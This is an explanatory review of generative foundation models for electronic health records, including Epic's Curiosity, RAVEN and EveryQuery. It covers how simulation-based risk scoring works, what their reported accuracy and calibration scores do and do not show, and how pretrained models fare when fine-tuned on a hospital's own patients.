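Solo and colleagues analyse a case equivalent to tossing a fair coin up to three times and stopping at the first heads. The chance of getting heads within three tosses is 0.875, and the three methods score the possible runs as follows.

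| Run | Chance of this run | Count | SCOPE | REACH |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heads | 1/2 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.875 |
| Tails, heads | 1/4 | 1 | 1.0 | 0.875 |
| Tails, tails, heads | 1/8 | 1 | 1.5 | 0.875 |
| Tails, tails, tails | 1/8 | 0 | 1.5 | 0.875 |
| Average | | 0.875 | 0.875 | 0.875 |

REACH gets the exact answer from one run. SCOPE is right on average, but its scores vary more than the simple counts do, and some are above 1, which is impossible for a probability. Capping them at 1 would make them valid probabilities but could bias the average downwards. Solo and colleagues prove that REACH never has a higher variance than counting or SCOPE. SCOPE has no such guarantee relative to counting, and tends to do worse than counting when the outcome is very likely.

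They tested the methods on 11 outcomes in MIMIC-IV and 10 of them at the University of Chicago's hospitals. Their models received the first 24 hours of each hospital stay and generated 100 futures. The researchers then measured how many tokens each method needed to stay within 0.01 of the AUROC from counting across all 100. The median reduction in tokens was 2.5-fold for SCOPE and 2.7-fold for REACH on MIMIC-IV, and 3.2-fold and 3.4-fold in Chicago. Reductions were far larger for some rare outcomes. For severely high sodium in MIMIC-IV, scoring one future with SCOPE did as well as counting across 85.

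For admission to intensive care, neither method saved anything on MIMIC-IV. Solo and colleagues think this is because doctors decide on these admissions, and earlier events in the record usually signal the decision. By the time the admission token is due, its probability is already close to zero or one, so a simple count loses little.

For each outcome, REACH has to generate a new ending without that outcome for every future that contains it. This takes few extra tokens for a rare outcome, but they add up across outcomes, and with all 11 outcomes in MIMIC-IV, REACH needed slightly more tokens than counting. SCOPE can score any number of outcomes from the same futures.

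Both methods require the outcome to be a single token. Death is a single token in Curiosity, but high potassium takes two, and a definition such as "codes at two outpatient visits" depends on a sequence of tokens. Developers would have to add special tokens to the training data to mark such outcomes. The proofs also assume that every simulated future reaches the end of the period, so neither method solves the problem of unfinished runs.

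### Asking for one probability directly

EveryQuery, Chandak and colleagues' model, calculates the probability of an event in a single pass, without simulating the patient's future. Its input is the patient's history and a query, such as a code for kidney disease and a period of one year. To train it, the researchers pair histories with random queries and look up the answers in the later parts of the records. In their first version, a second output predicted whether the record would end before the period did. Examples where it did end early trained only this second output.

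Calling EveryQuery zero-shot stretches the term, because it trains on labelled examples that a program creates automatically, including examples of every outcome used as a query in training. The clearest test of zero-shot prediction is therefore on codes never used as training queries. In the paper's first version, EveryQuery's average AUROC was 0.15 higher than that of counted simulations on those codes and 0.17 higher on the others. In the version for the ICML machine-learning conference, Chandak and colleagues found that the model could also handle periods absent from training, including some longer than any it had trained on.

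The latest version accepts more complicated queries, such as whether a patient will die before leaving intensive care. It had a higher AUROC than counting outcomes across simulations on all 38 clinical tasks in MIMIC-IV and on 94 of 100 tasks in a dataset of outpatient care. In a smaller intensive care database, with about 21,000 patients for training, its AUROC was higher on two-thirds of the tasks, but the average difference was not statistically significant. Its advantage in MIMIC-IV and the outpatient data was greatest for rare events.

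Part of that advantage comes from the baseline. Chandak and colleagues compared EveryQuery with plain counts from 20 simulated futures, which can only produce risks in steps of 5%. Simulating more futures, or scoring them with SCOPE or REACH, should narrow the gap for rare events. Simulation was clearly better on some common outcomes. For an emergency visit within a year of an outpatient appointment, which happened to 11% of patients, its AUROC was 0.82, compared with 0.73 for EveryQuery.

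EveryQuery needed about 582 times less computing per question than the 20 simulations. However, it needs another pass for each new question, while the same simulations can be searched again with almost no extra computing. At that ratio, simulation would need less computing overall if a hospital asked more than about 582 questions about a patient at one time.

EveryQuery's answers can also contradict each other. The chance of an event within a year should be at least as high as the chance within a month, and simulations guarantee this because they calculate both from the same simulated futures. EveryQuery's probabilities rose or held steady as the period lengthened, apart from negligible dips, for 98.5% of the patient and code pairs tested in MIMIC-IV and 87.5% in the smaller database. The query language also limits the questions users can ask. The first version did badly on 30-day readmission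 because 70 codes could indicate an admission and a query could include only one. Chandak and colleagues say that the language is still not universal.

### Whether simulated timelines explain a prediction

EveryQuery outputs only a number, with no simulated events for clinicians to examine. Waxler and colleagues argue that simulation has the advantage of "a unique form of interpretability", because clinicians can study the individual futures and see which events the model predicts will lead to an outcome.

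If 6 of 60 simulated futures contain a heart attack, a cardiologist can read those 6 and check whether the events before the heart attack make medical sense. A developer reading the futures might also spot signs of the shortcuts that Stanford HAI warns about, where a forecast depends on administrative items such as discharge codes instead of the patient's condition.

But a simulated future is part of the prediction and doesn't explain it. The six futures with heart attacks don't show whether the risk came from the patient's age, an old cholesterol result or the number of recent visits. The order of events can also mislead. Because of where Curiosity places diagnoses within a visit, a simulated patient may be diagnosed with high potassium before the test that detects it.

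Rare outcomes appear in few simulated futures, which leaves little to examine. If each patient has a 1% risk and 60 simulated futures, most patients will have no future that contains the outcome, and a third will have only one. A single future is one random draw from an enormous number of possibilities, so its details may be due to chance.

The evidence that simulated futures are realistic comes from comparisons across groups of patients. Waxler and colleagues generated 25 one-year futures for each of 20,000 patients and compared them with what happened. Diagnoses, drugs, tests and procedures, and pairs of them, appeared about as often in the simulations as in the real records. This makes it less likely that the model generates medical nonsense, but the comparison doesn't test whether an individual patient's simulated futures are right or whether reading them helps clinicians judge the model's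 predictions.

One way to look for the reasons for a prediction is to remove an item from the patient's history and simulate again. Random variation between simulations makes this difficult, because the difference between two estimates of about 10%, each from 60 simulated futures, has a standard error of 5.5 percentage points. Even a clear difference would show only how the model uses the item, not what would happen if a doctor changed the treatment.

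Redekop and colleagues examined which earlier tokens had the highest attention weights, the numbers that control how much the model draws on each part of its input. For heart failure, these tokens included an irregular heartbeat and a blood pressure drug, both medically plausible. For depression, they included obesity and hay fever. The analysis covered only cases in which the model ranked the disease first at some step. For heart failure at three months, these were fewer than 6% of the patients who developed it.

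SCOPE and REACH may be a better starting point, because they assign a probability to every step of a simulated future, even when the outcome never occurs. A developer could see where in a timeline the risk rises and which events tend to come just before it does. Solo and colleagues propose this as future work.

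## What the reported accuracy scores measure

The main evidence that one general model can do the work of many specialised ones comes from Epic's own tests. Waxler and colleagues tested the first Curiosity model on 78 tasks, from predicting heart attacks to estimating length of hospital stay.

### Curiosity against task-specific models

For most tasks, the researchers trained regression models and gradient-boosted trees on up to 5 million labelled patient histories. For some, they also trained a transformer, the kind of neural network Curiosity uses, from random starting values. Curiosity received no labelled examples and made every prediction by simulation. All the test patients came from the part of Cosmos that Epic had excluded from training.

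To test predictions of readmission, the researchers picked 10,000 people leaving hospital, 10.7% of whom returned within 30 days. They left out anyone who came back within a day, because those returns are often transfers or clerical errors. The largest version of Curiosity had an AUROC of 0.770, against 0.717 for the best task-specific model. The two smaller versions scored 0.706 and 0.723, so only the largest clearly outperformed the task-specific model.

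The table shows selected results, including those Nagarathnam and colleagues published for the 2026 model. A dash means they gave no score for that task.

| Task | Score | Best task-specific model | First Curiosity | Curiosity-0826-4B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Readmission within 30 days | AUROC | 0.717 | 0.770 | 0.799 |
| Length of stay | Average error, days | 3.34 | 2.85 | 2.77 |
| Kidney disease worsening from stage 2 to 3 within a year, in type 2 diabetes | AUROC | 0.710 | 0.762 | – |
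| Heart attack within a year, in hyperlipidaemia | AUROC | 0.855 | 0.809 | – |
| New chronic lung disease (COPD) within two years | AUROC | 0.828 | 0.839 | 0.841 |
| New heart failure within two years | AUROC | 0.894 | 0.891 | 0.902 |
| First heart attack within two years | AUROC | 0.852 | 0.801 | 0.816 |
| First heart attack within two years | PR-AUC | 0.063 | 0.092 | – |

Curiosity scored lower than the task-specific model on all eight diagnosis tasks for patients with hyperlipidaemia (high levels of fats in the blood), by 0.007 to 0.046. Waxler and colleagues say that the reason is unclear. They tested 14 combinations of patient group and outcome over both one year and three, and in 13 of them Curiosity did worse relative to the task-specific model over three years than over one. Longer simulations are more likely to run out of tokens, and the researchers discarded those that stopped early,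 which may partly explain the lower scores. It can't be the whole explanation, because Curiosity also scored lower on the one-year hyperlipidaemia tasks.

Curiosity had the higher AUROC on only one of the six new-disease tasks, COPD, but the higher PR-AUC on all six. This can happen because PR-AUC depends mostly on the patients with the highest predicted risks, while AUROC counts every pair of a patient who develops the disease and one who doesn't. Curiosity gives patients a risk of zero if the disease appears in none of their simulated futures. If that happened to 30% of the patients who develop the disease and 70% of those who don't, 21% of pairs would tie, and each tie counts as half right. A model that ordered 80% of those pairs correctly would gain 0.063 in AUROC without ranking the highest-risk patients any better. Waxler and colleagues also suspect that 60 simulations were too few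 for such rare outcomes.

Most of the AUROC differences for new disease are small enough to be due to chance. Nagarathnam and colleagues later calculated 95% confidence intervals for the first Curiosity model. Its interval for COPD, 0.820 to 0.858, includes the task-specific model's score of 0.828. Of the six diseases, only heart attack has a task-specific score outside Curiosity's interval, and Curiosity did worse on it. The PR-AUC results have no published intervals.

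### The 2026 model

Curiosity-0826-4B predicted readmission with an AUROC of 0.799 (interval 0.786 to 0.813), compared with 0.772 for the older model when Nagarathnam and colleagues tested it again. The average error in predicting length of stay fell from 2.85 to 2.77 days, well within the margin of uncertainty, although the old model had received the patient's main diagnosis and the new one had not. AUROC for predicting new disease rose slightly on five tasks and fell on one, asthma. For heart attack, it was 0.816, still below the task-specific model's 0.852.

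The new model's clearest gains were in predicting laboratory values. In the first study, task-specific models predicted all four values more accurately than Curiosity. For haemoglobin A1c, the average error was 1.05 percentage points for the task-specific models, 1.21 for Curiosity and 0.73 for the new model.

The new model can also predict recorded deaths. Its AUROC was 0.821 to 0.848 for deaths within 3 to 30 days of entering hospice care, 0.916 to 0.942 for deaths within 7 to 30 days of a hospital admission, and 0.921 for deaths within a year of an outpatient visit.

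A higher score among outpatients than among hospice patients would not show that the model has learned more about outpatients, because outpatients are easier to rank by risk of death. They include 20-year-olds coming for a vaccination and 90-year-olds with heart failure, and age alone would put most such pairs in the right order. Almost everyone in a hospice is close to death, so ranking them is much harder. Nagarathnam and colleagues published no simpler model of mortality for comparison, so it is unclear how much of the 0.921 comes from age.

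Gao and colleagues at New York University checked for this effect in their own model, RAVEN. They compared it with simple models that used only age, sex, race, ethnicity and counts of past visits and codes. For heart failure within two years, RAVEN's AUROC was 0.857 among all patients and 0.810 among those aged 45 or over, compared with 0.739 for the best simple model in the older group. RAVEN led in all 12 comparisons restricted by age or sex, so easy pairs had raised its scores but did not account for its lead.

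### Patients sent home with abdominal pain

*Post-ED Trajectory Prediction in Abdominal Pain with a Generative Medical Event Model* tested Curiosity on a narrower problem. The researchers randomly selected 3,000 of the about 150,000 adults in Cosmos who were discharged from emergency departments with abdominal pain in 2022. None of the 3,000 had been in Curiosity's training data. Curiosity had to predict what would happen to each patient over the next 30 days, including whether the patient would return and, if so, be admitted.

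About 4.1% of the patients came back and were ill enough to be admitted. Curiosity's AUROC for this outcome was 0.83 (95% interval 0.79 to 0.87), compared with 0.70 (0.65 to 0.75) for boosted trees trained for the task. Its PR-AUC was 0.37, compared with 0.13 for the boosted trees. This lead is larger than on most of Waxler and colleagues' tasks, though it is based on roughly 120 patients who had the outcome.

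The researchers also sorted the month after discharge into 36 possible trajectories. Curiosity predicted the correct one for 45.9% of patients and the boosted trees for 41.0%, a much smaller gap. The useful benchmark would be a rule that always guesses the most common trajectory. The simulated and observed chances of moving from one step to the next differed by a median of 1.3 percentage points across 45 such transitions. That is good agreement for the group as a whole, but the median doesn't show how large the errors were where the model did worst.

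### Repeated diagnoses

A hypothetical patient has 20 visits, and their record lists diabetes for the first time at visit 5 and again at every visit afterwards. A program that forecasts each visit by copying the diagnoses from the previous one would correctly predict 15 of the 16 diabetes entries, with no false alarms, but it would miss the first entry and so never predict diabetes before a doctor diagnosed it.

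Kraljevic and colleagues found in 2022 that Foresight did worse on new conditions than on repeated ones. *Foundation Models for Clinical Records at Health System Scale* (Rajamohan, Gao and colleagues, 2025) introduced the on-time rate to measure this problem. Among patients who develop a disease and whom the model flags at some point, it is the share flagged no later than the first recorded diagnosis, which would be zero for the copying program.

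They then reduced the weight of repeated codes in training. In RAVEN, the later version of this model, a code that has already appeared *c* times has weight λ<sup>c</sup>, down to a fixed minimum. With λ at 0.5, a diagnosis that has already appeared three times counts one-eighth as much as a new one. Gao and colleagues found that lowering λ from 1 to 0.25 nearly doubled the on-time rate for heart attacks, while PR-AUC over all events, old and new, tended to fall. A developer who compared only overall PR-AUC would have chosen a model with a lower on-time rate for heart attacks.

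The new weighting barely improved forecasts of new disease. With λ at 0.5, average AUROC across seven diseases rose from 0.772 to 0.780 for two-year forecasts and from 0.751 to 0.752 for five-year forecasts. Testing only on patients who don't already have the disease is a more direct remedy, and both RAVEN's and Curiosity's tests of new disease do this.

Some of Curiosity's other tests apparently do not exclude patients who already have the condition being predicted. Waxler and colleagues report an AUROC of 0.914 for diabetic neuropathy (nerve damage) within a year of a change in diabetes treatment, but they describe no rule that removes patients who already had it. In their test data, 34% of patients had a neuropathy code within one year and 60% within three, far too many for all of them to be new cases. Part of the high score probably comes from recognising existing neuropathy. The comparison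 with task-specific models is still fair, because they had the same patients, but 0.914 does not measure how well Curiosity predicts new nerve damage.

### Signs that a doctor already suspects the disease

A patient with jaundice sees a doctor, who orders an abdominal scan and a blood test for a tumour marker. Three weeks later the record contains a diagnosis of pancreatic cancer. A model that predicted the cancer after the scan would appear to have been three weeks early, but the doctor already suspected it when ordering the tests.

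This possibility affects a striking result in the first Curiosity study. Waxler and colleagues chose 18 diseases of the liver, pancreas, bile ducts, joints and connective tissue that doctors often confuse or diagnose late. At several points in the year before each diagnosis, they had Curiosity estimate the patient's risk of every disease in the same group. For most diseases, Curiosity estimated the risk of the correct diagnosis to be at least 10% in more than a quarter of patients weeks beforehand, and in more than half by the start of the visit at which the diagnosis first appeared. At that point, its AUROC was 0.818 for pancreatic cancer and 0.873 for alcoholic liver disease.

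The researchers withheld everything recorded after the start of the diagnostic visit, but Curiosity could still use orders from earlier visits. They acknowledge that their analysis cannot distinguish early detection from signs that clinicians were already investigating.

Curiosity was hardly better than chance at predicting acute pancreatitis, which comes on suddenly, until the day of diagnosis, but it flagged slowly developing diseases such as cancer and chronic hepatitis much earlier. This is somewhat reassuring, because the same pattern would be expected if the model were detecting the disease itself. But slow diseases also tend to be investigated for longer, so the pattern would also fit a model that was detecting the investigations.

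Leaving a gap between the prediction and the outcome can reduce the problem. Gao and colleagues excluded cases diagnosed within a year of the prediction, so their two-year forecasts cover only the second year. Most investigations already under way at the time of the prediction would have finished by then. Curiosity's tests of new disease have no such gap, so a correct prediction counts even if the patient is diagnosed a week later. This may not matter for planning beds or clinic appointments, because a hospital benefits from the forecast whatever its source. But a model that only reflects a doctor's existing suspicion doesn't help the doctor catch cancer earlier.

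### Diagnosis codes as the answer key

Researchers mark a prediction right or wrong by looking for codes in the record, and the codes can be wrong. In Waxler and colleagues' test of new dementia, one hospital stay with a qualifying code was enough to count as a case, and the qualifying codes include F05, which stands for delirium caused by a physical illness. A 75-year-old who became confused during pneumonia and then recovered could therefore count as a new case of dementia, and a model that predicted the pneumonia well would be scored as having predicted dementia.

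Missing codes cause the opposite error. Waxler and colleagues cite earlier research that relied on diagnosis codes and found fewer cases of lupus in Cosmos than expected. If a model correctly predicts lupus in an undiagnosed patient, the test counts the prediction as a false alarm.

Stricter definitions help somewhat. For the 18 commonly confused diseases, Waxler and colleagues required the code at two separate visits, because doctors sometimes enter a diagnosis only to justify a test that rules it out. Gao and colleagues suggest also requiring a confirming laboratory result or prescription, but warn that elaborate definitions are harder to transfer to hospitals that code differently. Neither approach finds patients whose disease never entered the record. A larger test set doesn't remove these errors, because it contains them in the same proportions.

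### What the competing models received

A general model can also look good because the models it is compared with are weak. In the first Curiosity study, the regression models and boosted trees received counts of how often each token had appeared in the patient's history, without the order of events. Because a laboratory test and its value are separate tokens, the counts also lose the link between them. They might show that a patient had six potassium tests, three glucose tests and four results in the top bin, but not whether the potassium or the glucose was high.

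Unlike the trees, the task-specific transformer received the full sequence. Waxler and colleagues tested it on only some of the tasks and trained it on about 1.3 million examples, while the trees could have up to 5 million. It generally performed worse than the trees but gave the best task-specific result for length of stay. The researchers leave to future work how much pretraining adds when task-specific models have unlimited computing power. Some of Curiosity's lead may therefore come from better input. Its losses are more informative for the same reason, since the trees predicted heart attacks better with much less information.

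The comparison models in the test of 18 diseases had a different disadvantage. Waxler and colleagues trained them to pick out each disease among patients with all kinds of diagnoses, then tested them on telling similar diseases apart. The models' AUROCs ranged from 0.438 to 0.609, roughly what guessing would give. The researchers justify this choice by saying that a hospital would use such models on a broad mix of patients. But a team that wanted to distinguish pancreatic cancer from pancreatitis would train a model on patients with those two diseases, and Curiosity has not been compared with a model trained that way.

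A simple baseline's score can depend heavily on how researchers calculate it. Both Curiosity studies tested how well the model predicted the diagnoses recorded at a single visit, and compared it with copying the patient's past diagnoses. For adults' office visits in the first study, copying had a PR-AUC of 0.098, against 0.548 for Curiosity. The second study copied diagnoses from the best of eight periods of past history, which scored 0.330, against 0.545 for the new Curiosity model. Curiosity's lead was less than half as large as in the first study.

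Gao and colleagues compared RAVEN with three models they built to simulate a patient's future event by event. In predicting new disease within two years, the three models had average AUROCs of 0.626 to 0.662, against RAVEN's 0.780. They did no better than chance for pancreatic cancer. Running up to 256 simulations per patient did not close the gap with RAVEN. The three models were trained on one health system's data and none of them is Epic's Curiosity, so the comparison can't show that RAVEN's method would beat Epic's.

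Gao and colleagues tested the foundation model RAVEN on records from Stanford, where it had less information than the task-specific models it was compared with. Differences in coding meant it could use only about a quarter of the data, and it had no labelled examples from Stanford. On some diagnoses it still beat task-specific models trained on up to 128 examples of each outcome. When those models were trained on all the available examples, the best of them beat RAVEN on all six diagnoses.

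### Good ranking, unreliable risks

RAVEN ranks patients about as well as a BERT-style model that the same team fine-tuned separately for each disease. Its average AUROC was 0.780 against 0.767 over two years, and 0.752 against 0.757 over five years, though its PR-AUC was lower over both periods. The ranking could be useful in practice, since the 5% of cases with the highest scores included 37% of new heart failure over two years. Of the 100 highest-scoring cases, 27 developed heart failure, compared with about 1 in 100 overall.

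The same scores are no use as percentages. Gao and colleagues calculated the Brier skill score, which compares a model's squared errors with those from giving every patient the average risk:

1 − (model's mean squared error) / (mean squared error from using the average risk)

A perfect model scores 1, and a model that does no better than predicting the average risk for everyone scores 0. RAVEN's raw outputs scored −0.152 over two years, which means their squared error was 15% larger than if everyone had been given the average. Predicted and observed risks differed by about 1.3 percentage points on average, which is more than the 1.1% risk of heart failure.

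Platt scaling, a simple correction, removed most of this error. It uses patients with known outcomes to fit a smooth curve that converts each raw score into a probability. It keeps patients in the same order, so AUROC does not change. The average gap between predicted and observed risk fell to less than 0.1 percentage points. The skill score rose to 0.015, which means squared error was still only 1.5% lower than from predicting the average risk for everyone. The gain is small because most patients never develop a rare disease, so the average is already close for them. Because the correction requires labelled outcomes, a hospital that needs reliable percentages cannot rely on zero-shot prediction alone.

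RAVEN and EveryQuery can also wrongly assign a lower risk to a longer period than to a shorter one. As the period lengthened from one year to five, RAVEN's raw scores rose or held steady at every step in only 20% to 47% of cases, depending on the disease.

Curiosity may not share RAVEN's errors, because RAVEN produces its scores in one pass while Curiosity counts simulated futures. But Waxler and colleagues published calibration curves for the first version of Curiosity only for how often patients would visit a clinic or hospital, not for disease risk. Nagarathnam and colleagues added curves for deaths, and caution that tests on past records do not show that simulated risks are reliable for individual patients.

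### How the tests have changed

Criticism of how these models are evaluated predates Curiosity. In 2023 Michael Wornow and colleagues reviewed more than 80 models in *The shaky foundations of large language models and foundation models for electronic health records*. According to Waxler and colleagues' summary of the review, developers had trained many of the models on narrow datasets, such as one hospital's records, and tested them on tasks that might have little to do with benefits to patients.

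Researchers responded with shared benchmarks, which test different models on the same tasks. Pang, Jeanselme and colleagues (2025) began *FoMoH* with the observation that pretrained models can do well even with few labelled examples, but that there is little agreement on whether they would be useful in clinical care. Waxler and colleagues note that the benchmark covers more than intensive care but focuses on fine-tuned models of about 100 million parameters. It therefore does not directly test a larger model that predicts by simulation, such as Curiosity.

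*Rethinking How We Evaluate Methodological Progress in Health AI* (Pollet and McDermott, 2026), a newer study, raises doubts about how much effort should go into choosing tasks. Pollet and McDermott used AI coding agents to rebuild 12 prediction methods, including BEHRT and MOTOR, in a common format. They tested the methods on two public hospital databases, each with ten tasks written by experts and ten generated at random. A random task is to predict whether some code will appear within some period, whether or not any doctor would care. The methods ranked in much the same order on the random tasks as on the expert ones. Each combination of database and task type gave one ranking, and any two of these four rankings agreed on the order of 76% to 92% of pairs of methods.

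Clinical tasks are still necessary. On an individual expert task, about one in six comparisons between two methods went against the overall ranking, compared with about one in ten on the random tasks. Random tasks can help a researcher choose a promising method, but a hospital that wants to predict kidney failure still has to test how well the method predicts it.

Boosted trees came first in all four settings, ahead of every pretrained neural network. They used a very wide, mostly empty table that covered the whole record. Logistic regression on the same table finished in the bottom three each time, so the success depended on both the trees and the table. BEHRT also finished in the bottom three each time. Another model was pretrained to predict the next event, as Curiosity is, and then fine-tuned. It came second in three settings and third in the other.

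Pollet and McDermott warn that their versions may contain errors, and they did not consult the original developers. Their databases come from critical care and are much smaller than Cosmos, so the study can't show what pretraining on more than 100 million patients adds. It does show that Curiosity has not yet been compared with the strongest available form of boosted trees, since Waxler and colleagues gave their trees only a count of each token.

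## Fine-tuning a shared model for a local task

A hospital can use its own patients' recorded outcomes to adapt a model pretrained elsewhere. This is most appealing when cases are few, as they are for some outcomes even at a large hospital. *A multi-center study on the adaptability of a shared foundation model* (Guo, Fries and colleagues, 2024) included 37,960 inpatients at the Hospital for Sick Children in Toronto, of whom 216 died in hospital and 92 developed severely low sodium. A pretrained model already represents similar histories in similar ways, so it only has to learn from these few cases which kinds of history carry the risk.

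### Three ways to adapt a model

The cheapest method leaves the pretrained network frozen, meaning that its parameters stay as they are. The network processes a patient's record up to the moment of prediction and produces a list of numbers that summarises it, called a representation. The hospital then fits a simple classifier, usually logistic regression, to the representations of patients whose outcomes it knows:

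risk = 1 / (1 + exp(−(b + w<sub>1</sub>r<sub>1</sub> + … + w<sub>n</sub>r<sub>n</sub>)))

Here r<sub>1</sub> to r<sub>n</sub> are the numbers in the representation, and fitting sets the weights *w* and the constant *b*. A Stanford model that several research groups have reused has 768 numbers in its representation, so the hospital fits 769 values and leaves the network's 141 million parameters unchanged.

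In full fine-tuning, the hospital trains the whole network further on its labelled patients, which changes the representation to suit the outcome. This takes more computing than keeping the network frozen, and with few cases the network may fit the peculiarities of those patients. Gupta, Delaney and Russo (2026), in *Evaluating Pretrained Language Semantics for Structured EHR Prediction Tasks*, trained the Stanford model to predict deaths in intensive care. Training took 0.14 hours on one graphics processor with the network frozen and 1.52 hours with fine-tuning.

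For larger networks, developers often use low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which freezes each large table of parameters *W* and learns a small correction to it, the product of two thin tables *B* and *A*. If *W* has 4,096 rows and columns, it holds 16.8 million numbers, while *B* and *A* together hold 131,072 at a rank of 16.

In continued pretraining, a hospital resumes the model's original training, usually next-event prediction, on its own patients' records so that the model learns local codes and habits. This requires many records but no labels. The hospital must still add a classifier or fine-tune the model for each outcome.

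### How far a few labelled cases go

In *EHRSHOT*, Wornow, Steinberg and colleagues (2023) published the Stanford model, a later version of CLMBR, along with the coded records of 6,739 Stanford patients and 15 prediction tasks. They had pretrained the model on the records of 2.57 million patients in about four days on a single graphics processor. For a small hospital, records are therefore probably scarcer than computing power.

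They kept the network frozen and fitted a logistic regression to *k* examples with the outcome and *k* without it, raising *k* from 1 to 128 and then using all the training data. They trained boosted trees on counts of the codes for the same examples. Up to *k* = 64, the pretrained model had the higher average AUROC in all four groups of tasks. Above that, the trees did better at predicting new diagnoses within a year, such as lupus or pancreatic cancer.

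Wornow and colleagues suggest two reasons. Training a model to predict the next code may prepare it poorly for predicting outcomes a year away. Also, if a few codes point strongly to a disease, tree-based models can pick them out directly once they have enough examples, while the pretrained model's general summary may obscure them. Only 13 test patients had coeliac disease, so some of the results rest on very few people. The test patients also came from the health system that supplied the pretraining data.

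### The Stanford model in Toronto and Boston

Guo and colleagues tested the model at two hospitals whose records had not been used to train it. The Toronto patients had a median age of 7, while the 44,055 adults from the Boston database MIMIC-IV had a median age of 56. The model was used to predict eight outcomes: death in hospital, a stay of at least seven days, readmission within 30 days and five dangerously abnormal test results. All predictions except readmission used data up to midnight on the day of admission.

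The table gives AUROC for boosted trees trained on local code counts, for the frozen Stanford model with a local classifier, and for the same model after continued pretraining on local records. All three used every labelled training example.

| Outcome | Toronto: trees | Toronto: frozen | Toronto: continued | Boston: trees | Boston: frozen | Boston: continued |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Death in hospital | 0.893 | 0.941 | 0.957 | 0.905 | 0.911 | 0.927 |
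| Stay of 7 days or more | 0.866 | 0.815 | 0.839 | 0.831 | 0.792 | 0.823 |
| Readmission | 0.783 | 0.774 | 0.804 | 0.619 | 0.695 | 0.673 |
| Low blood sugar | 0.880 | 0.915 | 0.918 | 0.790 | 0.812 | 0.837 |
| Low sodium | 0.783 | 0.925 | 0.957 | 0.798 | 0.817 | 0.845 |
| High potassium | 0.749 | 0.793 | 0.822 | 0.700 | 0.800 | 0.818 |
| Low platelets | 0.953 | 0.962 | 0.967 | 0.915 | 0.928 | 0.952 |
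| Severe anaemia | 0.919 | 0.918 | 0.946 | 0.878 | 0.854 | 0.875 |

After continued pretraining, the model's average AUROC was higher than the trees' by 0.044 in Toronto and 0.039 in Boston, and both differences were statistically significant. The frozen model's leads of 0.024 and 0.020 were not significant. In Toronto, low sodium accounts for nearly half of the gain from continued pretraining and about two-thirds of the frozen model's gain, but the test set had only about 14 cases of it.

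The trees did best at predicting long stays at both hospitals, even against models that the team pretrained from scratch on local records. Long stays were also by far the most common outcome, at 16% of patients in Toronto and 28% in Boston, so the trees had thousands of cases to learn from. In EHRSHOT, too, trees caught up as examples accumulated. The Stanford model was better calibrated, with or without continued pretraining. Its predicted and observed risks differed by 0.5 to 0.7 percentage points on average, compared with about 1.5 for the trees.

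The gains were larger when labels were scarce. Guo and colleagues repeated the training with 2 to 1,024 labelled examples, half of which had the outcome if there were enough cases. The frozen model's AUROC was on average 13% higher than that of trees trained on the same examples, and with continued pretraining it was 19% higher. With 128 examples, the model with continued pretraining matched the average AUROC of trees trained on all the data, which had over 100 times as many examples.

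A hospital could not get this result from 128 patients chosen at random. Severely low sodium affected about one Toronto inpatient in 400, so finding 64 cases would take about 26,000 admissions. A computer can label these cases from test results, so the difficulty is finding enough cases, not the staff time to label them. The researchers also chose the classifiers' settings using full-sized validation sets, which a hospital with only 128 labelled patients would not have.

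Training on equal numbers of patients with and without the outcome also inflates the predicted risks. Guo and colleagues corrected each risk *p* to

p′ = p / (p + (1 − p)(1 − b)/b)

where *b* is the real rate of the outcome. If 1% of patients have the outcome, a raw prediction of 50% becomes 1%. A hospital therefore needs a reliable estimate of its own rate before it can use the percentages.

Continued pretraining took 58% to 70% less time than pretraining a local model from scratch. With 10% of the Toronto records (roughly 160,000 patients) or 40% of the Boston records (roughly 116,000 patients), it matched the local models. When labels were plentiful, only continued pretraining clearly improved ranking, and it requires more records than many small hospitals hold.

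### Newer models and plentiful labels

Pang, Park and colleagues (2025) have since tested fine-tuning on much larger labelled datasets in *CEHR-XGPT*. They pretrained a model on the records of 2.6 million patients at Columbia University's hospital and adapted it to six tasks there, with between 48,000 and 722,000 patients each. The fine-tuned model had a higher AUROC than the frozen model on all six. The largest gain was in predicting stroke within a year of a diagnosis of atrial fibrillation (an irregular heartbeat), where AUROC rose from 0.741 to 0.783. Logistic regression on code counts reached 0.705 on the same task.

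These results show that pretraining can still help when labels are plentiful, but the baseline was weak. The comparison did not include boosted trees, and the paper reports only default software settings for the regression. The choice of pretraining mattered too. MOTOR, pretrained on Columbia's data and left frozen, beat the fine-tuned CEHR-XGPT on two tasks, including death within a year of going home (0.966 against 0.950). Unlike CEHR-XGPT, MOTOR received test results as input.

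Pang and colleagues then moved their model to EHRSHOT. Across the six new diagnoses, its average AUROC was 0.740 when frozen and 0.759 after fine-tuning, with the fine-tuned score only slightly above the 0.756 of MOTOR, an older pretrained model. On two rare diseases, the fine-tuned model scored below the best of four other methods (CLMBR, boosted trees, logistic regression and random forests). It scored 0.668 against 0.758 for coeliac disease, and 0.834 against 0.885 for pancreatic cancer. Fine-tuning made predictions worse for some rare diseases. In a version of the model without special training on time intervals, it lowered AUROC for coeliac disease from 0.624 to 0.539. Pang and colleagues suggest that a frozen model may be the safer choice when cases are very rare, but the evidence is weak because the test set had only 13 coeliac patients.

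A paper's conclusions can leave out a simple baseline that outperformed the new model. *Building the EHR Foundation Model via Next Event Prediction* (Chen, Pekis and Brown, 2025), from the company Standard Model Biomedicine, describes a language model trained on sequences of medical events and calls its AUROC of 0.59 for coeliac disease state-of-the-art. In the paper's own table, logistic regression scored 0.758 on the same task. Averaged over the six EHRSHOT diagnoses, logistic regression scored 0.749 and the new model 0.692.

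Their experiment with different numbers of labels is more informative. With 100 labelled patients, their model scored 0.577 on a time-based measure similar to AUROC, and a language model without the event training scored 0.546. With 20,000, the scores were 0.81 and 0.801. Adding labels raised the scores far more than the event training did.

Labels from a different group of patients can also help more than general pretraining. In *Benchmarking of pre-training strategies for electronic health record foundation models*, Mataraso, D'Souza and colleagues (2025) predicted serious heart problems within a year in 5,525 Stanford patients given doxorubicin, a cancer drug that can damage the heart. Without pretraining, AUROC was 0.64. Pretraining on masked codes from 405,679 patients who took blood pressure drugs raised it only to 0.65, but training first to predict heart problems in that larger group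 raised it to 0.70. For predicting death, however, AUROC was 0.78 for the model first trained on heart problems, 0.79 without pretraining and 0.81 with general pretraining. A hospital that knows which outcome it wants to predict, and can obtain labels for it elsewhere, may do better with a specialised starting model.

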